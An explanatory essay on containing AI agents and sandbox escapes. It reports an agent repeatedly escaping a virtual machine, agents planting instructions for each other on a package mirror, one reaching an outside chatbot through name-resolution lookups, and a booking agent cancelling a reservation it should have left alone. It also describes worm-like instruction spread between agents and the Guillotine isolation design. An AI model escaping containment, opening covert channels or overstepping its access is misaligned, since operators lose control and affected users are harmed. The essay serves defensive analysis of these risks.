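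Prompt updates would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, though, because nobody had yet published the flaws they exploited in the package mirror. Some common advice about stronger isolation may also already be out of date. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) cites an August experiment by Trail of Bits in which OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber repeatedly got out of a virtual machine. The firm concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is "not enough to contain a modern, cyber-capable AI agent". It blamed the amount of software that the agent could attack, including harmless-looking features such as a display.

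That finding is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a virtual machine alone, but it doesn't show that all virtual machines fail, since a microVM leaves out the display and most other devices. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) describes a proposal that goes further than removing features. Guillotine, by James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali, would confine powerful AI models with isolated networks, hardware controls and fail-safes like those of nuclear power plants. In their abstract, which appears in Schneier's *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, they warn that a hostile model might study the virtual machine software or the hardware beneath it. Guillotine is a design, and its safety against current models is untested.

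Another objection is that agents could still influence one another through permitted channels, even if nobody could break the isolation. In the passage Willison quotes, Green points out that OpenAI's agents left instructions for one another on the package mirror, and that these changed what the recipients did. If personal agents can read email and shared documents, similar instructions could spread between them like a worm, with each agent passing them on in messages it is allowed to send. Green also reports that OpenAI paused training runs of a new model in September after an agent used name resolution to reach an outside chatbot. The agent could carry on a conversation using only its ability to look up server names, which is a typical incidental permission.

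The Coalition for Secure AI makes a related distinction between containment and authority. In its example, an agent that booked gym sessions used its legitimate access to cancel a reservation it should have left alone. Running the agent on a separate kernel would not have prevented this. The remedy is to restrict the agent's account, for instance so that it can change only its own user's bookings.

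Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a position between security practitioners and safety researchers. They agree with the practitioners that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, and think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. But they reject the idea that decades-old security practice has already solved the problem, because agents will keep improving. Many safety researchers see the incidents mainly as failures of alignment, meaning that the models did not have the goals their developers intended, and expect agents to get better at hiding their reasoning. Kapoor and Narayanan think extra money would do more good if companies spent it on controlling agents. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

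Their case is persuasive for the incidents so far, where simple precautions, such as checking that the internet was off, would have helped. It is harder to assess for future models, because it depends on control methods improving as fast as the agents do. Anthropic says safeguards and training have steadily made failures less likely, but the damage one failure could do grows as agents get more access.

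How much isolation helps also depends on the task. If an agent only has to edit and test code, an operator can install the packages beforehand, turn off name resolution and run the agent in a small virtual machine with no network. An assistant that answers email has to read strangers' messages and send replies, so an attacker can use the permissions that its task requires.
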